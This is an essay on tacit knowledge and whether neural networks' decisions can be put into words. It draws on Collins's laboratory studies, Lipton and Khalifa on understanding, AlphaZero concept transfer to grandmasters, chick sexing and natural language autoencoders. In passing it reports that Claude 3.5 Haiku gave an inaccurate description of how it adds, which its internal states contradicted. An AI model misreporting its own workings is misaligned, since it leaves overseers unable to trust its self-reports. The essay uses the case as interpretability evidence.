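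The meaning of "expert system" changes between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it has to cover every readable set of rules that anyone could write. The history behind step 4 covers only the systems that people actually built, so it cannot show that every possible set of rules would be just as weak. By the same reasoning, someone in 1900 could have concluded that no machine could cross the Atlantic by air, because every flying machine built so far had been too weak.

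The history is even less relevant because engineers built expert systems by interviewing specialists, who could report only what they were able to put into words. The failure of these systems is therefore good evidence for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell, but poor evidence about what an investigator could find by other means. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false answer when asked how it adds, but researchers found its method by tracing its internal states. Cheng could reply that ordinary programs could already add, so this was never one of the valuable abilities. That is fair, but it doesn't fix the problem with step 3.

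Even if every step were sound, the argument would show only that readable rules miss something, not that they miss everything valuable. Cheng cites a 2025 theorem that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The theorem is better support than the history of expert systems, but the inputs on which a simple explanation fails may be trivial. The definition of a full explanation is also very demanding, since explaining a single decision doesn't require describing what the model does on every input.

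Cheng adds that a language model could not fully explain itself either, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a complex formal system from fully describing itself. The theorem actually says that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that covers basic arithmetic, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. It does not stop a system from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers have long written short programs that print their own full text. Cheng also objects that if a larger system explained the model, someone would have to explain the larger system. That would not stop the larger system from explaining the model, just as biologists explained the nerve impulse without first explaining their own brains.

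Cheng argues that no one could write down the skill of Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, even in principle and with any number of rules, because the variables involved continuously affect one another. Ding's best wrist angle at any moment depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force he has used, which depends on the earlier angle.

Equations describe relations of this kind all the time. Suppose the best angle *w*, in degrees, and the best depth *d*, in centimetres, depend on each other like this:

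*w* = 30 − 2*d* and *d* = *w*/4

Each equation depends on the other, but together they give an angle of 20 degrees and a depth of 5 centimetres. A list of if-then rules would need a separate entry for every depth, while the first equation covers them all, including those between any two entries. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations do the same for a real system that changes over time, in which a nerve cell's voltage affects how well its membrane conducts, which in turn affects the voltage. Cheng even appeals to scientists who describe skilled movement with differential equations. A short string of separate symbols can define a continuous curve exactly, although the paper classes formulas, like sentences, as "discrete" tools.

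Smolensky does not supply the missing support, because his argument rules out a complete description in everyday concepts but leaves room for one in numbers. A language model's program and weights are already such a description. The model is also not strictly continuous, since computer chips store each number with limited precision. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts that are exactly 1,000 items long. A list of the model's most likely next word for each prompt would be finite, although nobody could write or read it. The list's size makes it useless, and Cheng says that this kind of obstacle does not explain why knowledge is tacit.

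A real butcher's skill would involve many more than two variables, and perhaps nobody will ever find the right equations for it. For cycling, there is already a written formula. Polanyi's formula relates a rider's lean, speed and steering continuously, though it is useless to someone learning to ride. The sociologist Harry Collins holds that physics can in principle explain cycling completely, and that people cannot calculate fast enough to use the rules as they ride. Cheng rejects this view, but on this example, at least, Collins has the stronger argument.

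## Tacit knowledge in the sociology of expertise

Scientists publish papers partly so that others can repeat their work, which makes laboratories a good place to learn how much written instructions can convey. The British sociologist Harry Collins has studied physicists with this question in mind since 1970. Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021) quotes his view that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on separate facts or following formulas.

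### Lasers and banister rails

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser called the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In gas at ordinary pressure, an electric current tends to form an arc instead of spreading evenly. The TEA laser avoids this with pulses too short for an arc to form. Anyone who had already built one could put together a simple version in a few days.

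Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and some had access to preprints and internal reports. After the Canadians built theirs, every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Two attempts failed when the teacher "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

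Rivalry accounts for some of this. One scientist admitted that he told visitors the truth but not the whole truth, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But even experts who shared freely did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found them impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

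Collins and Thorne (2026) describe another such detail in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery, and someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, and the laser failed. People who had seen a working laser copied its layout, with the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This gave them a short wire, although they didn't know they needed one. Physicists later explained the difference by the wire's inductance, its resistance to sudden changes in current.

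The case shows that the instructions available in 1971 were inadequate, but it does not show that adequate instructions were impossible. Once physicists understood the inductance, they could tell a reader in one sentence to keep the wire short.

### Measuring how long sapphire rings

A later case involved much less secrecy. The quality factor of a material, Q, measures how long it goes on ringing after someone strikes it. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second and its vibration takes *t* seconds to fall to half its size, then

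Q = π*ft* / ln 2

Physicists wanted mirrors with a high Q for gravitational-wave detectors, and sapphire looked promising. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. The crystals vibrated roughly 40,000 times a second, so with a Q of 400 million the vibration would take about 37 minutes to halve. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

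Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how a group in Glasgow finally measured a high Q in sapphire. They spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week with them, but neither visit produced a high reading. He left a piece of sapphire behind. Over three weeks the group tried 20 ways of suspending it and never got a Q above about 20 million. He then told them that the piece was not as good as he had thought. They still trusted him, because they had seen how carefully he worked. During his next visit, in June 1999, they measured a Q of over 100 million, and one of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

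The Glasgow physicists learned to hang the crystal from a much shorter thread and to spend half as long pumping out the air before a trial run. They also learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days after the readings seemed to have settled. The thread needed grease where it touched the crystal, which the Russian supplied by running the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Only some of the Scots had suitable skin, and they recorded a switch "from George-grease back to Fred-grease" in their notebook. One of them judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal, and could say only that he had a feel for what was enough.

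A paper could have mentioned the thread and the pumping time. The right amount of grease was harder to convey because nobody had words for it, though someone with a sensitive enough balance might have weighed it. Visits were not strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported reproducing the Russian results independently, with tungsten wire. But the Glasgow group did learn from visits how long a competent person should expect to keep failing, which papers usually leave out.

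### Three reasons why something stays unsaid

Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, which usually occur together. The first, which he calls relational, goes unsaid because of how people relate to one another. An expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the learner needs to hear. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins writes that such knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". The expert can often state it once asked the right question. With the laser's short wire, the experts had to understand why their own lasers worked before they could state it. New techniques keep adding knowledge of this kind, so a science never finishes writing it all down.

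Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. The cyclist cannot state it, but a scientist can, and Collins thinks a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by following Polanyi's formula for steering. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's book, objects that he confuses what someone knows with the task they know how to do. Engineers may be able to write out in full the procedure a machine uses to type, but this does not show how a skilled typist knows where the keys are.

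The objection matters for networks too, because an investigator who has described a network's task in words may still have to explain the mechanism.

Collective tacit knowledge, Collins's third kind, belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in it. Balancing on a bicycle relies on somatic tacit knowledge, but riding through traffic also requires a sense of what other road users expect. Collins gave a more abstract example in 1974, the use of the letter *x* in algebra. It means the same in chalk as in print, but a capital X may mean something else. It can stand for a different number in every equation yet be used the same way in all of them. As one adds rules like these, the list comes to resemble a record of every past use of *x*, and it still does not determine how to use *x* the next time.

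Collins thinks that neither the members of a society nor the scientists who study them can put collective knowledge into words "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may explain it tomorrow. His claim is therefore a forecast about science, and is much more modest than Cheng's claim that no set of rules could ever capture a butcher's skill.

Language models use *x* correctly in most contexts although nobody gave them the rules. That fits the forecast, since the engineers did not have to put the knowledge into words to get it into the model. It fits less well with the idea that one has to live in a society to acquire such knowledge, unless reading what the society has written counts as living in it. Collins and Thorne partly accept this. They say that neural networks come much closer than earlier AI to being embedded in human societies, but are not fully embedded.

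### Talking like a physicist

People can also learn much of what a group knows without learning to do its work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field, acquired through long conversation with its practitioners. Managers of scientific projects and reviewers who judge work outside their own speciality need it. A fluent speaker knows what to say next, which takes more than memorised facts.

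Collins learned to discuss gravitational-wave physics with physicists in the field, though he could not have built a detector. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the necessary noise level and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked a good question in reply, which was whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique for increasing the light in the detector that the larger machines would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that power recycling could bring new sources of noise, though he thought they would be routine engineering problems.

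To test such fluency, Collins and his colleagues adapted the imitation game, in which a judge questions a practitioner and a pretender without knowing which is which. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports that Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions set by an expert. Nine researchers in the field then tried to pick out the real physicist. Seven were unsure, and the other two chose Collins.

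Colour-blind people also passed as people with normal colour vision. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers' explanation that colour-blind people have spent their whole lives among people who talk about colour. According to *Experiments with interactional expertise*, judges in the game could still identify pretenders who had not been immersed in the group's language.

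Collins and Evans go further and conjecture that no test confined to language could distinguish a fully fluent outsider from a practitioner. They did not really believe this when they began testing people who had been blind from an early age, and they were surprised to see no limit. They now think the conjecture needs modifying for some conditions that affect early brain development.

The physics test is weaker evidence than its result suggests, because it had only nine judges and the answers were edited to remove differences in style. The organisers also banned mathematical questions, although mathematics is a large part of what physicists say to one another. Still, the experiments make it plausible that people who never practise a field can acquire much of its practitioners' understanding through conversation. This is also a reason not to infer a skill from fluent talk about it. Claude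 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a competent description of carrying the 1 but had not used that method.

### Do the members of a group share anything?

The philosopher Stephen Turner has long doubted that collective tacit knowledge exists. In *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, Turner (2013) accuses Collins of confusing the social with the collective. The laboratory studies support the social claim that people learn by interacting, but evidence about interaction does not establish the collective claim that they thereby come to hold the same piece of knowledge. Turner argues that a purely social account of how people understand one another would explain everything that collective tacit knowledge is supposed to explain.

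Collins's own cases give some support to Turner's view. The laboratories with working lasers had electrodes of different designs, made in different ways, and may have relied on different habits. Quine's Danish schoolboys likewise spoke the same English while following different rules. If two people respond alike, and correct each other when they don't, they can work together even if their habits or rules differ.

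A defender of Collins can point out that a cyclist can be wrong about what counts as riding properly in traffic, because that depends on other people's expectations. This shows that the standard is collective, but Turner could accept that and still deny that everyone who meets it has the same hidden knowledge.

The dispute affects what an investigator could hope to describe. In Collins's view, there is a single body of knowledge that no one has yet managed to describe. If Turner is right, there may be no single thing to describe, only many people's habits and the ways they adjust to each other. Each of these might be describable, but the description would be very long.

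### A fringe paper and a goat

Collins and Thorne apply the idea of collective knowledge to language models. They start from a 2014 study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physicist who argued that the standard detectors could not work. It looked professional, and one respondent remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The physicists nevertheless decided not to pursue it. Collins put together eight grounds for their decision:

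1. Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style was wrong.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
6. He had little record of scientific accomplishment.
7. The journal and the paper mostly cited a small circle of the same people.
8. It was a typical anti-relativity paper, and that argument was long over.

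Collins supplied the first ground from his knowledge of the field, and the physicists gave the other seven. He and Thorne call the grounds almost entirely tacit and say that scientists acquire them mainly by talking in small, closed groups, which language models cannot join. But the physicists put their seven into words when asked, and a program could check several against a database of publications. It is harder to state how much each ground should count and when to make an exception. Some respondents mentioned the risk of ignoring an unknown Einstein, and physicists had once considered an equally unlikely claim by Joe Weber, a respected pioneer of the field.

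Collins and Thorne also tested 20 language models in April 2025 on a version of the Monty Hall problem in which survivors play the game after the apocalypse. In the standard problem, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to B. A contestant who wants the car should switch, because B has a 2/3 chance of holding it and A has only a 1/3 chance. All 20 models recommended switching, and none considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. A survivor who wants a goat should keep A, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one, compared with 1/3 for B.

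Collins and Thorne received 14 replies from people and discarded four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. The other ten all raised the possibility that the goat was now the better prize, though some got the odds wrong. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers had just explained the ordinary puzzle to these people, which may have drawn their attention to what was different. But that probably does not account for the whole gap between ten out of ten and none out of 20.

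Collins and Thorne's explanation of the gap is less convincing. They argue that models seem to grow cleverer mainly because people write more for them to learn from, and that models fail on questions nobody has discussed. In 2023 ChatGPT recommended switching even when the boxes had glass doors, through which the contestant could see the car, but it later got this right. They presume that it had learned from discussion of the mistake or that its developers had corrected it. Yet when Collins invented a version in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes, ChatGPT handled that perfectly too, and Collins and Thorne admit that they do not know how. They expect models to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of its publication. That would not show that their explanation is the better one, because a model that had become better at reasoning would also solve the puzzle, so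 only unpublished puzzles can distinguish the two explanations.

Much harder unpublished problems have since come from mathematics. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) discusses a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The counterexample was found with the AI model Fable in July 2026. Roughly, the conjecture gives a condition under which one set of polynomial formulas can be undone by another. Mathematicians had tried to settle it for decades, so the model could not have copied the answer from existing discussion. This refutes the general claim that models fail on whatever people have not yet written about.

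Collins and Thorne can still defend a narrower claim. They expect machines to contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where everyone agrees on the rules and progress consists of solving set puzzles. A short calculation can verify the counterexample, whoever or whatever found it, but physicists have no such test for deciding whether a strange paper is worth reading. Success in mathematics is weak evidence about judgements of that kind.

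### Explanations need trained readers

The counterexample also shows that a complete statement can leave its readers without an explanation. Chuma and colleagues report that the mathematician Terence Tao thought the counterexample looked like a "massive miracle" as first presented, and wrote a "digestion" of it for himself. Grant Sanderson, who makes films explaining mathematics, wrote on Tao's blog that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". The formulas were explicit and correct from the start, but mathematicians still had to connect them with things they already understood. Tao did this by writing more, for readers with similar training.

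An account of a network depends on its readers in the same way. As with the laser's circuit diagram, someone who has worked with many diagrams of the features behind a network's answers will know which small effects are safe to ignore and which labels are overstated, while a newcomer may not. The missing advice could often be put into words, so this does not prove that explanations of networks are ineffable. But readers would need competence to understand that advice too, so whether an account explains enough depends partly on what a community has trained its members to do with it.

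Communities also have to decide which methods to trust. Collins studied the dispute over whether Weber had detected gravitational waves, and described a problem he called the experimenter's regress. Physicists could tell whether a detector worked only by checking whether it gave the right result, but they disagreed about what the right result was. According to the *Annotated bibliography* (2023) on the philosophy of astrophysics, Collins holds that there is usually no rational way out, and that scientists settle such disputes by rules of thumb, rhetoric and pressure. Interpretability researchers face something similar when two tools divide a network's activity into different features and nobody knows independently what the right features are.

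Interpretability researchers are better placed than Weber's critics were, because they can test a tool on a small network they already understand and can predict the result of an intervention before making it. Swapping out the "6 plus 9" feature changed the year that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted, and that result did not depend on persuasion. Experiments do not settle in the same way whether "6 plus 9" is the best label, or how much untraced activity an explanation may leave out. Researchers answer these questions by the standards of their field, and an engineer or a judge may reasonably apply different ones.

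Outsiders can judge those standards better if researchers report their failures. Collins proposed that experimenters publish how many attempts a result took and how many it still takes, giving an invented example of 165 runs over 17 months. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar by reporting how seldom their tracing gave satisfying insight.

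## The view that examples and practice can explain

The physicists who copied the TEA laser learned from a working machine what they had not learned from its circuit diagram. In "Understanding without Explanation" (2009), Peter Lipton argued that people can gain more than a skill this way. A model, an image or practice with a machine can help someone understand why something happens, even if nobody states an explanation and the learner couldn't state one. If he was right, people might come to understand a network's decisions by studying well-chosen examples of them.

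### Learning from an orrery

Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but every couple of years it moves backwards for some weeks. Someone who turns the handle of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can see that this happens because the Earth moves faster on its smaller orbit and overtakes Mars. She now knows the cause, though she may be unable to describe it without pointing at the orrery. Lipton thought that a scientist who has learned through long use how a complicated machine behaves may likewise know causes that she can't describe.

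Lipton identified understanding with the benefits an explanation brings, rather than with the explanation itself. Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* lists these benefits as knowledge of causes, of what is necessary, of what is possible, and of how different things fit together. Lipton argued that people can get each of them without an explanation. Galileo, for example, imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier things fell faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one, yet the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone because it weighs more. The contradiction shows that weight cannot determine how fast things fall, but doesn't explain why. Galileo's argument is in words, however, so it doesn't show that understanding can do without them, and the orrery is a better example of that.

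Lipton reserved the word "explanation" for something explicit, writing that "there is such a thing as tacit understanding, but not tacit explanation". In his terms, the orrery doesn't explain the motion of Mars, but it gives people what they wanted from an explanation.

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, replies that understanding why something happens means grasping a correct explanation of it. He treats explanations as sets of propositions, but denies that people can always say what they grasp. On his view, the person with the orrery grasps an explanation but can't put it into words. Accepting the right statements isn't enough for understanding, because someone can accept them all, as Ryle's pupil does, without seeing how the conclusion follows. The explanation must also be correct, as in Craver's account, so someone who drew the wrong lesson from a set of examples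 would not understand, even if she felt sure that she did.

Khalifa accepts that Lipton's cases involve understanding without explanation, but argues that a good explanation would always provide more understanding. In his example, Andrew learns from an orrery why Mars moves backwards but cannot describe it. Belle learns the same thing and can describe it, so she also knows which words refer to the causes. One could object that this knowledge is about language rather than planets. Khalifa answers that science often advances when people work out what its technical terms refer to, and that students who say their essays hide the depth of their understanding are rarely convincing. He adds that if Andrew can use the orrery to show other people the cause, his demonstration may be an explanation, just as an account in sign language would be.

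Much of this dispute is about what to call an explanation. But Khalifa also makes the substantive claim that whenever people gain understanding without an explanation, some correct explanation would give them more understanding without making superhuman demands. This is easy to accept for Mars, because astronomers have already written the explanation, but less obvious for a network that relies on patterns for which nobody has a concept.

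### Pictures that excite a unit

Researchers often use examples to explain parts of image-recognition networks. They show people the pictures that a unit responds to most strongly and leave them to notice what the pictures have in common. The pictures may be ordinary photographs or images that a program makes by adjusting pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible.

Borowski and colleagues compared photographs with synthetic images as examples of what excites a unit in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants studied example images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 92% of the time after studying photographs and 82% after studying synthetic images; guessing would have given 50%. They did not have to name what the unit detected, so this is good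 evidence that people can learn from examples to predict a unit's behaviour without stating a rule.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), set a harder task. Participants saw a photograph with a patch covered in one of two places and judged which patch affected the unit's response more. They were right 60% of the time with no examples, 68% with synthetic images and about 67% with photographs. Examples helped people much less in telling which part of a picture caused the response than in the earlier study. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine vision networks and found that none had units easier to interpret from examples than those of GoogLeNet, a 2014 network.

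### Finding chess ideas that have no name

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and to teach them to grandmasters through examples.

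AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a line of moves that the program prefers and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of numbers *v*, with one entry for each number in a layer's activation. Multiplying each entry by the matching number and adding up the results, written *v*·*z* for an activation *z*, gives a score for the concept's presence. They looked for a *v* that scores at least as high throughout the preferred line as in the lower-rated ones:

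minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the activation at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the activation at the same step of a lower-rated one. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. An all-zero *v* would satisfy the inequalities but represent nothing. If an activation had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the other, then *v* = (0, 1, 0) would score 5 for the first and 3 for the second, as required. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

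This search doesn't require anyone to name a concept in advance. Schut and colleagues ran it on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, disagreed about the best move. They hoped to find ideas the program had learned late in training. They then looked for prototypes of each concept, which are further positions where the same *v* satisfies the inequalities.

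Many of the resulting lists represented familiar ideas or applied only to a single position. To remove these, the researchers first tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much more with the prototypes, and reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

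They then tested for novelty. They fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and used the activations to construct two sets of basic patterns, *h*₁, *h*₂, … for the human games and *a*₁, *a*₂, … for AlphaZero's. The novelty score compares how well each set can rebuild *v*:

novelty = min over β of ‖*v* − Σᵢ βᵢ*h*ᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖*v* − Σᵢ γᵢ*a*ᵢ‖²

The two terms are the errors that remain with the best weights β and γ. A positive score means the patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuild the concept more accurately. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive however many patterns they used. This test removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

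This is weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem. The lists came from AlphaZero's lines of play, so patterns from its games had an advantage. A concept could also pass because it is rare in grandmasters' games, even if some players know it well.

### What four grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human study. Each received three or four concepts, with no names or definitions. They first solved four puzzles for each concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

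| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, reports rises of 42, 25, 16 and 6 points, and the 2025 version repeats them. The third figure differs from the published table only in rounding. The fourth would be right for 7 correct answers out of 16, but the table gives 7 out of 15. Each grandmaster is said to have seen 36 to 48 puzzles, but this seems to count the first set twice, because they studied it again with the solutions. The before and after scores are each based on only 12 to 16 puzzles.

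Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average rise of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores can change only by whole puzzles. With eight rises, two falls and three unchanged scores, an average rise of 0.85 implies a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still real, but it is much less certain than the published error suggests.

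It is also unclear what caused the grandmasters' improvement. There was no control group of grandmasters who studied other puzzles, and with four puzzles per concept at each stage, the second set could easily have been less difficult by chance. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study phase may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think players of this strength are less prone to this. In their experiment with the student network, training on one concept's prototypes also made the student better at random positions, and by more than training on random positions did. If people learn in a similar way, some of the grandmasters' improvement may have had nothing to do with the particular concepts.

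The study also involved words. The researchers gave no definitions, but they asked the grandmasters to summarise their thinking at each stage. One explained that a queen move was useful because it stopped an enemy knight, protected a pawn and prepared a later advance that he called "not natural".

In another puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, and White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later only because of that weakness. This is a good explanation in words of why AlphaZero's move was better than the grandmaster's.

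It is much harder to say what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, but they admit that the common element is not obvious, and their description would fit countless positions. The grandmaster who studied this concept still improved from zero correct out of four to two out of four. If the improvement came from the concept, the examples conveyed something that no one has yet managed to state, as Lipton would expect. Khalifa could reply that someone may state it later.

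### A minute of instruction

Hatcheries need to separate newly hatched chicks by sex, and professionals do this by glancing at a tiny bump, called the bead, inside the opening under the tail. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts say in many cases they have no idea how they decide, and just "see" whether a chick is male or female. This makes chick sexing look like an ideal example of a skill that people can learn only by practice.

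Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested that. They interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in 18 photographs. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead was rounded outwards in males and flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed that this was a useful sign. They then wrote a one-page instruction sheet that told readers where to find the bead, compared the male shape to a ball or a watermelon and the female shape to an upside-down pine tree, and included a few sketches. It took about a minute to read.

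People with no experience judged 60.5% of the photographs correctly before reading the sheet and 84% afterwards. Sixteen others who took the test twice without the sheet scored 59% the first time and 54% the second. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72%.

Biederman and Shiffrar think it highly unlikely that their novices could have matched the professionals at the actual job, partly because handling the chicks also takes skill. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, while professionals at work can gently squeeze a live chick to see how the bead changes shape. They are right more than 98% of the time on the job.

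The claim that the skill takes years is also misleading. The professionals estimated that they had needed only about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and spent the following years learning rare types. They had trained by practising on live birds while an expert checked the results, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram. So the long training does not show that the skill could not be put into words, because hatcheries had never tried teaching it with the right words.

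People's mistakes are more informative than their scores. Before the novices read the sheet, they and the professionals tended to find different photographs difficult (a correlation of 0.21). Afterwards, the two groups tended to get the same ones wrong (0.82). In one photograph, the camera angle made a female's hollow bead look rounded, and all five professionals called the chick male. This suggests that the professionals relied on the bead's shape, whether or not they could have said so.

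But examples still had a role. The sheet contained sketches as well as words, and its rule does not work for rare types whose beads have a misleading shape. The professionals said they learned those types case by case, and Biederman and Shiffrar recommend an album of labelled pictures for them. The grandmasters' puzzles may be like chick sexing before 1987, when a short description was possible but nobody had found it, or they may be like the rare types. The study of AlphaZero did not include a group that received a written description, so its results don't show which is true.

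### Making the same decision and knowing why it was made

A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move may have learned to recognise good moves of that kind without learning what made AlphaZero choose it. Similarly, a child who carries digits gets the same sums as Claude 3.5 Haiku by a different method. Counting how often the grandmaster and AlphaZero agree therefore cannot show whether he has learned how AlphaZero chooses its moves or only how to recognise good ones.

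A better test would use cases where the program's decision differs from the best one, as the photograph of the hollow bead did for chicks. Researchers can create such cases by intervening on the network. They could replace the part of AlphaZero's activations that corresponds to a concept's *v* with its value from a position where the concept is absent, and record how the program's moves change. If the moves never changed, the concept would not explain AlphaZero's decisions, even if people could learn it well.

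If they did change, the researchers could divide strong players into three groups. One would study the concept's prototypes, another would study the same number of unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, and the last would read a short description without any puzzles. Nobody would see the altered program play. Everyone would then get new positions and answer two questions: what is the best move, and what would the altered program play instead? The possible results for the players who studied prototypes would mean different things:

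| Best moves | Altered program's moves | What the prototypes taught |
|---|---|---|
| No better than after unrelated puzzles | No better | Nothing specific to the concept |
| Better | No better | How to make similar decisions |
| Better | Better | Something about why the program makes them |

The last result would support Lipton if the players could not say how they made their predictions. If the players' remarks then helped the group with the written description to predict equally well, that would support Khalifa, because someone would have turned the tacit understanding into a statement that others could use. Testing a single concept would not show which view is right, since some concepts may be easy to describe and others not. The researchers would also need far more than four puzzles per concept, which is a lot to ask of world champions but not of strong club players working on simpler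 concepts.

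## How much of a network's internal state can be put into words

Whether people ever need examples to understand a network depends partly on how much of its internal state words can describe. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic published two tools that produce words from activations. Another model could use the first tool's texts to rebuild activations with 60% to 80% of their variation. The words found by the second tool accounted for less than 10%. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things, and neither measures the share of a network's decisions that words can explain.

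### Automatic labels for features

Before these tools, researchers mostly described one feature at a time. A sparse autoencoder can find millions of features, far too many for people to label, so language models label them instead. A program finds the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and a language model writes a label summarising what they have in common. Researchers then score the label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text.

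Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label can score well by describing something that merely accompanies what the feature responds to, a weakness the method's inventors also acknowledged. If a feature responds to apologies, and most apologies in the test passages come from customer service, the label "customer service" will score well too.

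*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) labels features without using passages. It inserts the pattern of numbers that defines a feature into a language model and trains the model to write the label. After 12,000 training examples, the largest model's labels agreed with the existing ones for 48% of new features at an early layer and 24.5% at a late one. The smallest model's labels agreed for at most 20%. Since the existing labels came from the passage-based method, agreement does not show that either label is right. Meng and colleagues also left out features whose existing labels were vague or poorly supported, so their results do not cover the features that are hardest to describe.

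### From an activation to a text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a whole activation at once, in ordinary language. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the model under study on some text and record its activation at one layer and one word.
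2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short descriptions of it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the descriptions and produces a list of numbers as long as the activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its list closer to the original activation, and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a close match.

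In this main stage of training, nobody supplies correct descriptions. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

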